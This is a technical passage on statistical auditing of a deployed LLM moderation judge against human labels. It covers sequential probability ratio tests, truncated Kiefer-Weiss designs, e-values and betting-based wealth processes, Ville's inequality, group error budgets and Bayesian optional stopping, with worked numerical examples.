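For a judge at 85%, the null hypotheses of the alarm test (*p* ≥ 90%) and the clearance test (*p* ≤ 80%) are both false, so an alarm and a clearance would both be correct. With enough labels both will usually occur, in an order that depends on chance. The auditor has to specify in advance what happens when both occur, for instance that the judge stays in service while engineers look for the cause of the decline.

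A single cut-off at 85% would avoid this overlap but make the tests extremely slow for judges close to 85%. Suppose the auditor checks once, accepts a 5% risk of error and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The auditor would need about 100 labels to distinguish 80% from 90%, but about 10,700, or nearly nine months of auditing, to distinguish 86% from 85%. The gap between the levels should therefore cover the range in which either decision would be acceptable.

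Absolute levels, such as 80% and 90%, suit an audit in which the harm from wrong verdicts determines what is tolerable. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow levels relative to a baseline, so that an alarm means, for example, that accuracy has fallen more than five points from its original value. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also adds a fixed tolerance to the original error rate. A relative level adjusts for the difficulty of the task, including the limits that human disagreement imposes, but it holds a judge that was weak at launch to a weak standard. A judge that started at 82% would not violate a five-point tolerance until it fell below 77%, which is lower than the failing level in the running example.

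The baseline is an estimate. For the moderation judge, a 95% interval around the launch result of 90% runs from about 87% to 92%. Podkopaev and Ramdas account for this by allocating part of the error budget, typically half, to a bound for the launch baseline. An absolute healthy level copied from the launch result has the same uncertainty. If the true rate was already 88% at launch, an alarm that it is below 90% is correct but does not show that the judge has changed. It is sensible to base an absolute failing level on harm and set the healthy level slightly below what the judge reliably achieved at launch.

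### Dividing the error probability

If the agreement rate *p* is constant, the clearance and alarm tests can each use the full 5% error budget. A false clearance requires *p* to be at most 80% and a false alarm requires it to be at least 90%, so at most one of these mistakes is possible. If the rate changes during the audit, both become possible, and the chance of making at least one is at most 10%.

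Further tests are necessary because an average can hide a weak group. In *ATOD* (2026), a judge of dialogues agreed with a manual audit on 94.0% of all decisions but on only 81.6% of those about whether an unprompted action was helpful. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports judge-human kappas from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Performance can also vary with the source of the items. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge mark biology answers from two models and found a *J* of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

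If an alarm in any group counts as an alarm about the judge, each test adds a chance of error, so the auditor must divide the error budget among the tests. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Bonferroni correction when monitoring reports of harm from many groups of people. The auditor does not need to divide the budget if clearing the judge requires every group to pass. If one group is failing, the auditor can wrongly clear the judge only if that group's own test errs, which has a probability of at most 5%. The auditor does need to divide the budget to clear some groups and not others.

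Suppose the moderation judge handles three languages and the auditor runs six alarm tests. The overall test gets 2.5% and each of the others gets 0.5%, for a total of 5%. The next table shows how long it takes to collect enough labels for a 90% chance of an alarm when agreement in the group is 80%. It assumes the same levels for every group and a single check at a sample size fixed in advance.

| Alarm test | Labels a day | Error probability | Days if each test used 5% | Days after the split |
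|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 40 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Posts humans would allow | 38 | 0.5% | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Posts humans would remove | 2 | 0.5% | 51 | 83 |
| Language with 70% of posts | 28 | 0.5% | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Language with 25% of posts | 10 | 0.5% | 10 | 17 |
| Language with 5% of posts | 2 | 0.5% | 51 | 83 |

Cutting the error probability to a tenth of its value raises the number of labels needed from about 101 to 165, or 63%. In a sequential test that stops when the evidence reaches 1/α, the number of labels grows roughly with ln(1/α), so the same cut raises it by about 77%. The shortage of labels in small groups causes a much longer delay than the correction does. The auditor can shorten that delay by sampling a rare language more heavily, as long as the audit probabilities are known.

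*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes a monitor that applies a Bonferroni correction to repeated checks as well as to groups. With *G* groups, the check of one group after *n* labels gets an error budget of α/(*G* × *n*(*n* + 1)). These budgets add up to α across all groups and an endless series of checks. With α at 5% and 1,000 labels in a group, the interval extends 9.4 percentage points to either side of the observed rate for one group and 9.8 points for six. A single planned check of one group would give 4.3 points. Nearly all the extra width therefore comes from allowing endless checks rather than from covering more groups.

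The auditor must choose the groups before seeing their results. *meval* (2025) describes choosing them afterwards as "hypothesizing after the results are known". An auditor who notices five disagreements about posts in one dialect can start a new test for that dialect, but only with fresh labels and error probability reserved in advance.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show how to investigate such suspicions without a list of groups. Their null hypothesis is that every subgroup above a minimum size meets the required level. The auditor uses past results to choose the subgroup for each new label, and all the labels contribute to one running measure of evidence. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that some subgroup is failing. A second hypothesis is that the auditor's search will settle on failing subgroups within a set number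 of labels. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit. A pass shows that no large subgroup is failing only if the search would eventually have found one that was. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

### The written plan

Fiedler recommends that reports on model judges state the quantity they estimate, how the human labels were collected, what the intervals represent and how good the judge is in each class. An auditor who intends to act on the results should record the following before the first label:

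- the measure, with any severity weights, and the classes and groups that get their own tests
- the random procedure that selects items for labelling
- the reviewers and their written rules, the number of labels per item and the way to settle disagreements
- the healthy and failing levels, and the baseline and tolerance if the levels are relative
- the error probability of every test, including any reserve for groups added later
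- the action that follows a clearance, an alarm or both

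## The sequential probability ratio test on agree and disagree labels

Once the plan sets a healthy level, a failing level and the error probabilities, the auditor can use the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the classical test for deciding between two rates. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the SPRT. After every label, the test compares how probable the labels so far would be at each level.

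The ratio Λ starts at 1. An agreement has probability 0.8 at the failing level and 0.9 at the healthy level, so each agreement multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Each disagreement multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. After *A* agreements and *D* disagreements,

Λ = (0.8/0.9)^*A* × (0.2/0.1)^*D*.

If both error probabilities are 5%, the auditor raises an alarm when Λ reaches 19 and clears the judge to stay in service when Λ falls to 1/19. Between these thresholds, the auditor waits for another label. A first day with 32 agreements and 8 disagreements gives a Λ of 5.9, and one with 36 and 4 gives 0.23, so the auditor would continue in either case.

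One disagreement cancels about six agreements. The earliest possible alarm therefore comes after five disagreements in a row, and the earliest possible clearance after 25 agreements in a row. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a count of disagreements, which an auditor can look up without calculating Λ:

| Labels so far | Clear the judge if disagreements are at most | Raise an alarm if disagreements are at least |
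|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 10 |
| 80 | 7 | 16 |
| 120 | 13 | 22 |
| 200 | 25 | 33 |

### Where the thresholds come from

Let *a* be the probability of an alarm at 90% agreement and *b* the probability of a clearance at 80%. Every sequence of labels that ends with Λ at or above an upper threshold *U* is at least *U* times as probable at 80% as at 90%. Adding up all these sequences gives 1 − *b* ≥ *Ua*. The same argument for a lower threshold *L* gives *b* ≤ *L*(1 − *a*). *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves both inequalities this way and shows that they become equalities if Λ always lands exactly on a threshold. Setting *a* = α and *b* = β and solving then gives Wald's thresholds:

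*U* = (1 − β)/α and *L* = β/(1 − α).

With both errors at 5%, these are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

Λ usually jumps past the threshold, which is called overshoot. A disagreement doubles the ratio, so an alarm can come at any value from 19 to almost 38. An agreement lowers it by only 11%, so a clearance always comes just below 1/19. For the moderation judge, overshoot reduces the false alarm probability to about 4.0% at the healthy level and the false clearance probability to about 4.8% at the failing level, both below the planned 5%. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) calculates exact thresholds for the same pair of rates. Error probabilities of 5% each require stopping at about 14.9 and 1/17.8.

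Wald's thresholds keep the sum of the two error rates within α + β but allow either one to exceed its own target (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*). Here neither error rate could exceed 5.26%. Thresholds of 1/α and β, or 20 and 1/20, guarantee both targets and require only one or two extra labels on average. The guarantee for the upper threshold follows from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that the likelihood ratio ever grows large when the null hypothesis is true.

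The guarantees also hold for judges with agreement rates above 90% or below 80%. At an agreement rate *p*, the expected factor for the next label is *p* × 0.8/0.9 + (1 − *p*) × 2. This equals 1 at 90% and is smaller at higher rates, so a judge at 95% is less likely to cause a false alarm than one at 90%. By the same reasoning, a judge below 80% is less likely to be falsely cleared than one at 80%.

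Fischer and Ramdas also recover some of the evidence lost when the ratio overshoots the threshold. Suppose an auditor testing only for an alarm has reached Λ = 15, with a threshold of 20. A disagreement would raise the ratio to 30, but 20 is enough. If the auditor caps the result at 20, the expected factor at the healthy level drops from 1 to 0.933. The auditor can use the difference to increase the factor for an agreement, so that an agreement lowers the ratio to 14.4 instead of 13.3. In Fischer and Ramdas's simulations with normally distributed data, this adjustment reduced the number of observations by 3.4% to 11.8%. The reduction was smaller in a test on yes-or-no data, where each observation moved the ratio only slightly.

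### How many labels the test needs

Wald's identity gives the expected length. It states that the expected total of a random number of independent, identically distributed terms equals the expected number of terms times the expected value of one term, provided the stopping rule uses only past data and has a finite expected length. Here the terms are the changes in ln Λ. An agreement changes it by −0.118 and a disagreement by +0.693, so the average change per label is

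- at 80% agreement: 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693 = +0.0444
- at 90% agreement: 0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693 = −0.0367.

If we ignore overshoot, the test ends when the log-likelihood ratio reaches ln 19 = 2.94 or −2.94. For a judge with 80% agreement, the ratio ends at 2.94 with probability 95% and at −2.94 with probability 5%, so its expected final value is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65. Dividing this by 0.0444, the expected increase per label, gives an expected length of about 60 labels. For a judge with 90% agreement, the expected final value is −2.65 and the expected length is about 72 labels.

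| | Labels | Days at 40 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| SPRT, agreement 80% | 60 (65 with overshoot) | 1.5 (1.6) |
| SPRT, agreement 90% | 72 (75 with overshoot) | 1.8 (1.9) |
| Single check with the same 5% errors | 135 | 3.4 |

The usual approximation for a single check, (1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.645√(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1², gives 133 labels. The exact binomial calculation by Novikov and colleagues gives 135.

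Test length varies a lot. For a judge at exactly 90%, about 28% of tests end on the first day, and 36% are still running after two days. A little over 10% need more than the 135 labels of a single check. An auditor who has promised a decision by a certain date therefore needs a plan for long runs, even though the average test is short.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test, including one of fixed size, whose two error probabilities are both no larger than those of an SPRT needs at least as many observations on average under both hypotheses. The lecture notes call this result "unexpectedly strong", because one might have expected another test to save labels at 80% by using more at 90%.

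The theorem applies when each hypothesis specifies the distribution completely and the observations are independent and identically distributed under both. For agreement labels, this means *p* is exactly 80% or exactly 90% and stays constant throughout the test. Random selection makes the independence assumption reasonable, but a reviewer who misreads a rule for a whole afternoon would produce clustered disagreements. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that Lai showed in 1981 that the SPRT remains nearly optimal for some dependent data as the error probabilities approach zero, but this gives little assurance about a two-day test with 5% error probabilities.

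With thresholds of 19 and 1/19, the SPRT's actual error rates are about 4.0% and 4.8%, and it is the shortest test among those with error rates no higher than these. A test that uses the full 5% for each error can be slightly shorter.

### Judges between the two levels

The test takes longest on average when the true agreement rate lies between the two hypothesized rates, where the theorem's guarantee does not apply. At an agreement rate of about 85.5%, the effects of agreements and disagreements on ln Λ cancel on average, so the test ends only when random variation moves the ratio to one of the thresholds.

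Novikov and colleagues measured this for an agreement rate of about 86%. They compared the SPRT with the solution to the Kiefer–Weiss problem, which is the test with the smallest worst-case expected length. All three tests in the table have the same error probability at 80% and at 90%.

| Error probability at each level | Test | Average labels at about 86% | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
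| 5% | SPRT | 107 | 410 | None |
| 5% | Kiefer–Weiss | 95 | 205 | 308 |
| 5% | Single check | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 0.1% | SPRT | 583 | 2,280 | None |
| 0.1% | Kiefer–Weiss | 364 | 592 | 721 |
| 0.1% | Single check | 479 | 479 | 479 |

With 5% errors, the SPRT uses fewer labels on average than a single check, but one test in a hundred lasts more than ten days. With 0.1% errors, it uses more labels on average than a single check.

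The Kiefer–Weiss test is truncated, so it has a maximum number of labels. Novikov and colleagues construct it by assigning a penalty to each label and each kind of error, then working backwards from the last permitted label. For every possible count of disagreements, they compare the penalty for raising an alarm or clearing the judge now with the expected penalty for continuing. The range of counts in which the test continues narrows as labels accumulate and closes at the maximum. Across the pairs of rates they studied, a single check still used roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as many observations as these tests when one of the hypotheses was true and the two error probabilities were similar. A moderation team that needs an answer within eight days has a strong reason to choose this version.

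A simpler option is to run the ordinary SPRT and stop without a decision after, say, 200 labels. This cutoff cannot increase the chance of either error, because it only removes opportunities to cross a threshold. If the plan instead forces an alarm or a clearance at label 200, the auditor must recalculate the error probabilities.

For judges whose agreement rate falls between the test's two hypothesized rates, a quick answer may not be very useful. Novikov and colleagues note that at the rate in the table, the decision is nearly equally likely to go either way. Since either decision is acceptable in this range, the main drawback is the time reviewers spend.

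### Other alternatives and mixtures

The SPRT tests for one particular failure. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the SPRT requires known distributions, so they use other methods to monitor a deployed model. This objection matters little for yes-or-no labels, because *p* determines their whole distribution. It matters more for a severity-weighted loss, where many combinations of missed violations and wrongful removals can produce the same average.

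Even with yes-or-no labels, the chosen alternative affects what the test can find. Suppose the auditor drops the lower threshold and raises an alarm whenever Λ reaches 20. Fischer and Ramdas call this a power-one SPRT, because it is certain to raise an alarm eventually if agreement is 80%. A judge with 87% agreement is also below the healthy level, but its ratio tends to fall, and the test raises an alarm only a little over a third of the time. Replacing 80% with 87% in the formula for Λ would make an alarm certain for this judge, after about 650 labels on average, but would slow the detection of a serious failure.

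A mixture SPRT averages the likelihood ratios for several alternatives, with weights fixed in advance. *A New Framework for Online Testing of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2020) traces the method to Robbins in 1970. An auditor could give half the weight to 80% and half to 87%. If a judge at 87% produces 696 agreements and 104 disagreements in 800 labels, the ratio for 80% falls to 0.00005 while the ratio for 87% reaches 40. Their average is 20, so the auditor raises an alarm after 20 days. If a test aimed only at 80% had not raised an alarm early, it would almost certainly not have raised one by then.

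The average of valid ratios is also valid, so the false alarm guarantee stays the same. Averaging two ratios delays the alarm, because one must reach about 40 instead of 20 if the other contributes little. Doubling the required ratio adds about 16 labels at an agreement rate of 80% and 150 at 87%. The auditor can spread the weight over every rate below 90% instead of picking two. Companies also use these weighted averages, called mixtures, in online experiments that compare versions of a website while the results come in.

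The auditor can also estimate the alternative from earlier labels and use it to score the next one. The estimate must be predictable, meaning that it cannot use the label it is about to score. Fitting the alternative to all the labels, including the newest, and then calculating Λ from those same labels would exaggerate the evidence against the judge. In simulations by Fischer and Ramdas, this plug-in version needed more observations than a test given the correct alternative from the start.

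### A rate that changes during the test

The expected lengths and the optimality theorem assume a constant agreement rate. The false alarm guarantee requires only that each new label have at least a 90% chance of agreement, given the earlier labels, so it still holds for a judge whose agreement rate varies between 92% and 97%.

A late decline is harder to detect because Λ retains the whole record. Suppose a power-one SPRT has run for 1,000 labels on a judge at 90%, bringing ln Λ down to about −37, and agreement then drops to 80%. ln Λ now rises by 0.0444 per label, so an alarm takes roughly 890 more labels, or 22 days, compared with less than two days for a judge that was failing from the start. The two-sided test usually clears a healthy judge within days and then stops, so it cannot detect a later decline. Restarting the test reduces both problems, but each restart adds another chance of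 a false alarm.

### A likelihood-ratio test built on a verifier's scores

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies a likelihood-ratio test to a different question, whether one run of an AI agent will succeed. The agent works in steps, such as calculations or searches, and a verifier, which can be a model judge, scores the work after each step. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, and the method flags the run when the scores are strong evidence against this.

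The ratio after step *t* is the probability density of the scores so far among unsuccessful runs divided by their density among successful runs. These densities are unknown, so E-valuator learns their ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step, it trains a classifier that estimates the chance of success from the scores so far. It then divides the estimated odds of failure by the odds of failure among past runs. If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.4/0.6) = 6.

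With the true densities, a threshold of 1/α would keep the chance of ever flagging a successful run at or below α. The learned ratio contains errors, so Sadhuka and colleagues also offer a threshold based on the highest ratios reached in other successful runs, called calibration runs. This threshold keeps the false alarm rate at or below α with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration runs.

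On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the allowed false alarm rate was 50%. The calibrated threshold flagged 81% of unsuccessful runs and 48% of successful ones, while the 1/α threshold flagged 62% and 21%. A rule that only recalibrated the verifier's scores flagged 84% of unsuccessful runs, but its false alarm rate was 61%, above the limit. In long chess games, errors in the learned ratio caused the 1/α threshold to exceed its false alarm limit when α was small. A couple of hundred calibration runs were generally enough, but 50 were sometimes too few.

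E-valuator's guarantee, like the guarantees calibrated at launch, relies only on calibration data and assumes that the relationship between scores and outcomes hasn't changed since. If a new version of the verifier started giving failed runs high scores, E-valuator would miss more failures and have no labels to reveal the problem. An audit of the judge uses new human labels to test that relationship. A team could audit E-valuator the same way, by having people check a random sample of runs and marking each flag or pass as right or wrong.

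## E-values: evidence that can be checked after every label

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the payoff of a bet in which the auditor stakes one unit and, under the null hypothesis, gets back at most one unit on average. A payoff of 20 or more is strong evidence against the null hypothesis, because it has a probability of at most 5% if the null hypothesis is true. If the probability were higher, the average payoff would exceed 20 × 5% = 1.

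In a sequential audit, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it on each new label. The resulting wealth measures the evidence so far. It is an e-value at every stopping time, and statisticians call a process with this property an e-process. Ramdas and Wang (2024) write in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that these names are only about five years old, but Ville developed the mathematics of such betting games in 1939.

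### Wealth in the alarm test

The null hypothesis of the alarm test is that the judge's agreement rate is at least 90%. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if the judge and the human agree on label *i* and 0 if they disagree. The wealth starts at *W*₀ = 1, and after *n* labels it is

*W*ₙ = (1 + λ₁(0.90 − *X*₁)) × (1 + λ₂(0.90 − *X*₂)) × … × (1 + λₙ(0.90 − *X*ₙ)).

The bet on label *i* is λᵢ, a number between 0 and 10. A disagreement multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.9λᵢ, and an agreement multiplies it by 1 − 0.1λᵢ. A bet of 0 leaves the wealth unchanged, and a bet above 10 would make it negative after an agreement.

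Each bet must be predictable, meaning that the auditor chooses it before seeing the label. An auditor who saw the labels first could bet 10 on every disagreement and 0 on every agreement. The wealth would then grow tenfold at each disagreement and never shrink, however good the judge was.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of agreement on label *i*, given all the earlier labels. Because λᵢ is already fixed, the expected factor is

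1 + λᵢ(0.90 − *p*ᵢ).

If *p*ᵢ is at least 90%, the term in brackets is zero or negative and the expected factor is at most one. The expected wealth after the next label is therefore no larger than the current wealth:

𝔼[*W*ᵢ | *X*₁, …, *X*ᵢ₋₁] ≤ *W*ᵢ₋₁.

A process with this property is a supermartingale. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at one describes the wealth of a gambler who bets at fair or unfavourable odds.

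As with the ratio test, the agreement rate may vary over time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) show in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that the argument holds even if an opponent sees each bet before choosing the distribution of the next observation, as long as that distribution's mean satisfies the hypothesis. Hostile users who knew the auditor's bets therefore could not raise the risk of a false alarm. If they pushed agreement below 90%, an alarm would be correct.

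The same formula works for any measurement between 0 and 1, including the severity-weighted loss that was awkward for the SPRT. Suppose the loss is 0 for an agreement, 0.2 for a wrongful removal and 1 for a missed violation, and the healthy level is an average loss of 0.05. The factor is then 1 + λ(loss − 0.05). With λ = 4, the three outcomes multiply the wealth by 0.8, 1.6 and 4.8. The auditor does not need to know how often each kind of error occurs.

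### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality states that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, an auditor who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

To prove this, suppose the auditor bets 0 once the wealth reaches 1/α. This is a predictable choice, so the expected wealth after *n* labels is still at most one. Let *r* be the probability that the wealth has reached 1/α by then. The final wealth is at least 1/α in those cases and at least zero in all others, so the expected wealth is at least *r*/α. Since it is also at most one, *r* is at most α. This holds for every *n*, so it also holds for an audit with no end date.

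*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the everyday example of a series of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most one half.

Because of overshoot, the threshold of 1/α is slightly stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives a lower threshold for investigators who commit to a maximum number of observations. They may stop earlier, but continuing past the maximum can break the guarantee. The lower threshold would suit a two-week trial of a new judge better than monitoring without an end date.

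The guarantee also holds if the auditor changes. Ramdas and Wang prove that a second investigator can take over the wealth and continue with newly designed bets, even if the earlier results prompted the decision to continue. The second investigator must keep the inherited wealth even when it is low, because resetting it to one would create another chance of a false alarm.

### The ratio test as a bet

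With λ = 10/9, or about 1.11, an agreement multiplies the wealth by 1 − 0.111 = 0.889 and a disagreement multiplies it by 2. These are exactly the factors 0.8/0.9 and 0.2/0.1 in the likelihood ratio for 80% against 90%. More generally, a bet of

λ = (0.90 − *q*)/0.09

gives the likelihood ratio for an agreement rate *q* against 90%. Every bet thus implies a particular alternative. For example, λ = 0.33 is aimed at a judge with 87% agreement and λ = 10 at one that never agrees.

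The previous section showed that the ratio test for 80% against 90% controls false alarms at every agreement rate of 90% or more. According to Ramdas and Wang, no other e-value valid for that whole range has a higher expected logarithm when agreement is 80%. Covering the whole range therefore doesn't lower the expected logarithm compared with testing 90% alone.

Suppose that four of the first ten labels are disagreements. The wealth is then

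2⁴ × 0.889⁶ ≈ 7.9,

which is not enough for an alarm. If the next label is also a disagreement, the wealth rises to 15.8, and another disagreement takes it to 31.6. The auditor raises an alarm after 12 labels. At 80% agreement, an alarm takes about 67 labels on average, plus a few for overshoot.

### Wealth in the clearance test

The null hypothesis of the clearance test is that agreement is at most 80%, so the auditor now bets on agreement. Each label multiplies the clearance wealth by

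1 + λ(*X* − 0.80),

where λ lies between 0 and 1.25. If the probability of agreement is at most 80%, the expected factor is again at most one, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

With λ = 0.625, an agreement multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a disagreement halves it. A first day with 36 agreements and 4 disagreements gives a wealth of 4.3. A second day with the same counts raises it to 18.8, and one more agreement is then enough to clear the judge.

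The factors 1.125 and 0.5 are the reciprocals of those in the ratio test. At 90% agreement, the logarithm of the wealth therefore rises by an average of 0.0367 per label, the same rate at which ln Λ fell. Clearance is expected to take about 82 labels, or two days, which is ln 20 (about 3.00) divided by 0.0367. At 85% agreement, the wealth tends to shrink with this bet. Halving λ to about 0.31 would make it grow, but clearance would take about 360 labels.

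### Choosing the size of the bet

The average change in the logarithm of the wealth also shows how to choose λ in the alarm test. If the agreement rate *p* and the bet stay constant, this change is

*g* = *p* ln(1 − 0.1λ) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 + 0.9λ)

per label. This is the growth rate. If it is positive, the wealth reaches 1/α after about ln(1/α)/*g* labels. The growth rate is highest when the alternative implied by the bet is the true agreement rate, so the best bet is λ = (0.90 − *p*)/0.09.

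Kelly proposed maximising expected logarithmic growth in 1956. Maximising expected wealth instead would almost certainly lose everything. At 80% agreement, λ = 10 maximises expected wealth, doubling it at each label, but the first agreement permanently reduces the actual wealth to zero. The chance of having any wealth left after ten labels is about one in ten million. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this mistake "betting the farm".

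The next table shows the approximate number of labels until an alarm for three constant bets, ignoring overshoot.

| Bet | Alternative it implies | True agreement 87% | True agreement 80% | True agreement 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.33 | 87% | 650 | 118 | 54 |
| λ = 1.11 | 80% | Wealth tends to shrink | 67 | 24 |
| λ = 2.22 | 70% | Wealth tends to shrink | 160 | 19 |

Betting too little delays the alarm, while betting too much may prevent it from ever coming. At 80% agreement, the wealth tends to shrink with bets above about 2.6. If in doubt, an auditor should therefore bet somewhat less than the estimated optimum. The false alarm guarantee holds for any predictable bet between 0 and 10.

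The plug-in method from the previous section replaces *p* in the formula for the best bet with an estimate from past labels. The raw share of agreement is a dangerous estimate. If the first label is a disagreement, the estimated agreement rate is 0% and the next bet is 10, so a single agreement would reduce the wealth to zero. Ramdas and colleagues advise smoothing the estimate slightly.

For example, the auditor could start with nine imaginary agreements and one imaginary disagreement, and bet nothing while the estimate is 90% or more. The table applies this rule to 12 labels like those above, with the disagreements in a particular order.

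| Label | Outcome | Wealth with λ = 1.11 | Plug-in bet | Wealth with plug-in bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | 0.89 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Disagree | 1.78 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Agree | 1.58 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 4 | Agree | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 5 | Disagree | 2.81 | 0.48 | 1.24 |
| 6 | Agree | 2.50 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 7 | Disagree | 4.99 | 0.97 | 2.07 |
| 8 | Agree | 4.44 | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| 9 | Agree | 3.95 | 1.36 | 1.52 |
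| 10 | Disagree | 7.89 | 1.23 | 3.20 |
| 11 | Disagree | 15.8 | 1.67 | 8.01 |
| 12 | Disagree | 31.6 | 2.06 | 22.9 |

The plug-in bets start small and gain nothing from the first disagreement, but they grow as disagreements accumulate. Both methods raise an alarm at label 12. The order of the labels affects the final wealth with plug-in bets, because each bet depends on the labels before it, but not with a constant bet.

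Ramdas and Wang describe a related rule that uses whichever constant bet would have grown the wealth fastest on past labels. They suggest staking at most half of the wealth, which here means λ is at most 5.

Under the mixture method, the auditor divides the initial unit among many bets and adds up the results. Suppose the auditor spreads it evenly over all values of λ from 0 to 10, and 20 of the first 100 labels are disagreements. The mixture's wealth is then about 9.4, compared with 85 for λ = 1.11 alone. At a steady rate of one disagreement in five labels, the mixture would reach 20 after about 120 labels, compared with about 70 for λ = 1.11. The mixture is slower in this case, but it will eventually raise an alarm at any constant agreement rate below 90%.

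Reporting only whichever bet made the most money would exaggerate the evidence, because the maximum of several e-values is not generally an e-value.

In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use a mixture to test whether an update changed a model's accuracy, combining human labels with a model judge's predictions. They estimate the best bet, then average the wealth over every fraction of it from 0 to 1. After *n* labels, the logarithm of the average wealth is at most ln(*n* + 1) + 1 below the logarithm of the wealth from the best fraction chosen in hindsight. This bound grows slowly, while the logarithm of the wealth grows in proportion to *n* when the judge is worse than the null hypothesis allows, so averaging is a reasonable default for a long audit. A bet aimed at the failing level is faster if the main concern is a sudden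 collapse to about 80%.

### P-values when the auditor can stop at any time

An ordinary p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If the null hypothesis is that the judge agrees with human labels 90% of the time, the probability of four or more disagreements in ten labels is 1.3%. This p-value is correct only if the auditor fixed the number of labels in advance.

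The option to stop early can invalidate a p-value even if it is never used. Ramdas and Wang describe a data scientist who plans to collect 10,000 observations. He looks at the data after 5,000 and would stop if the result were extreme, but it isn't, so he continues to 10,000 and obtains a p-value of 0.04. That p-value is wrong because his sample size could have been different. To correct it, he would have to work out what he would have done with every possible interim result. An e-process avoids this problem because the wealth is a valid e-value whether he stops at 5,000 or 10,000.

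The wealth also gives an anytime-valid p-value, which is one divided by the highest wealth so far. In the ten-label example this is 1/7.9, or 12.7%, and after 12 labels it is 3.2%. The 12.7% is higher than the 1.3% largely because it allows the auditor to stop at any time. Ramdas and Wang warn that such p-values can exaggerate the evidence, because they never rise when later labels favour the null hypothesis. They compare this to judging a company by the most money it ever had. An auditor should therefore report the current wealth too.

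### The case for Bayesian monitoring

A Bayesian auditor starts with a prior probability that the judge is failing and updates it as labels arrive. To get the posterior odds, the auditor multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the labels under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If the only possibilities are 80% and 90% agreement, the Bayes factor in favour of 80% equals the alarm wealth with λ = 1.11.

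The two methods use this number differently. Suppose that 10% of comparable judges are failing. The probability that this one is failing is then 47% after ten labels with four disagreements, and it rises to 78% after the two further disagreements. With a prior probability of 50%, the figures would be 89% and 97%. The probability that the judge is failing depends on how common failing judges are as well as on the wealth, so a wealth of more than 20 does not mean that this probability is at least 95%.

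A direct probability is useful to someone who must decide whether to pay for a full investigation, and it does not depend on the stopping rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof. Once the labels are known, the rule determines whether the auditor stops, so the probability of stopping given those labels is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out of the odds. Edwards and colleagues argued in 1963 that it is "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven". *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) adds that an experimenter who reports a Bayes factor cannot mislead anyone by concealing such a rule.

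Posterior odds also stay calibrated under optional stopping. If the prior describes how often each situation occurs, then among audits that stop at odds of 10 to 1 that a judge is failing, ten judges are failing for every one that is not. Rouder showed this in 2014 with 40,000 simulated experiments that stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or after 25 observations.

### What the Bayesian guarantee leaves out

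Calibration holds on average over the prior, so its value depends on whether anyone believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated Rouder's experiment with a common default prior, but kept the true effect fixed instead of drawing a new one from the prior each time. The reported odds were only slightly off with a fixed sample size, but with optional stopping, odds that led to an early stop were substantially too high on average. Other plausible effects gave similar results.

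De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians who use Jeffreys' prior, a standard default for yes-or-no data, whether they would accept a bet that it implies. This prior makes a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% about ten times as probable as one between 49% and 51%. Most declined the bet, so they evidently did not believe the prior. De Heide and Grünwald accept that optional stopping is much less of a problem for someone who does.

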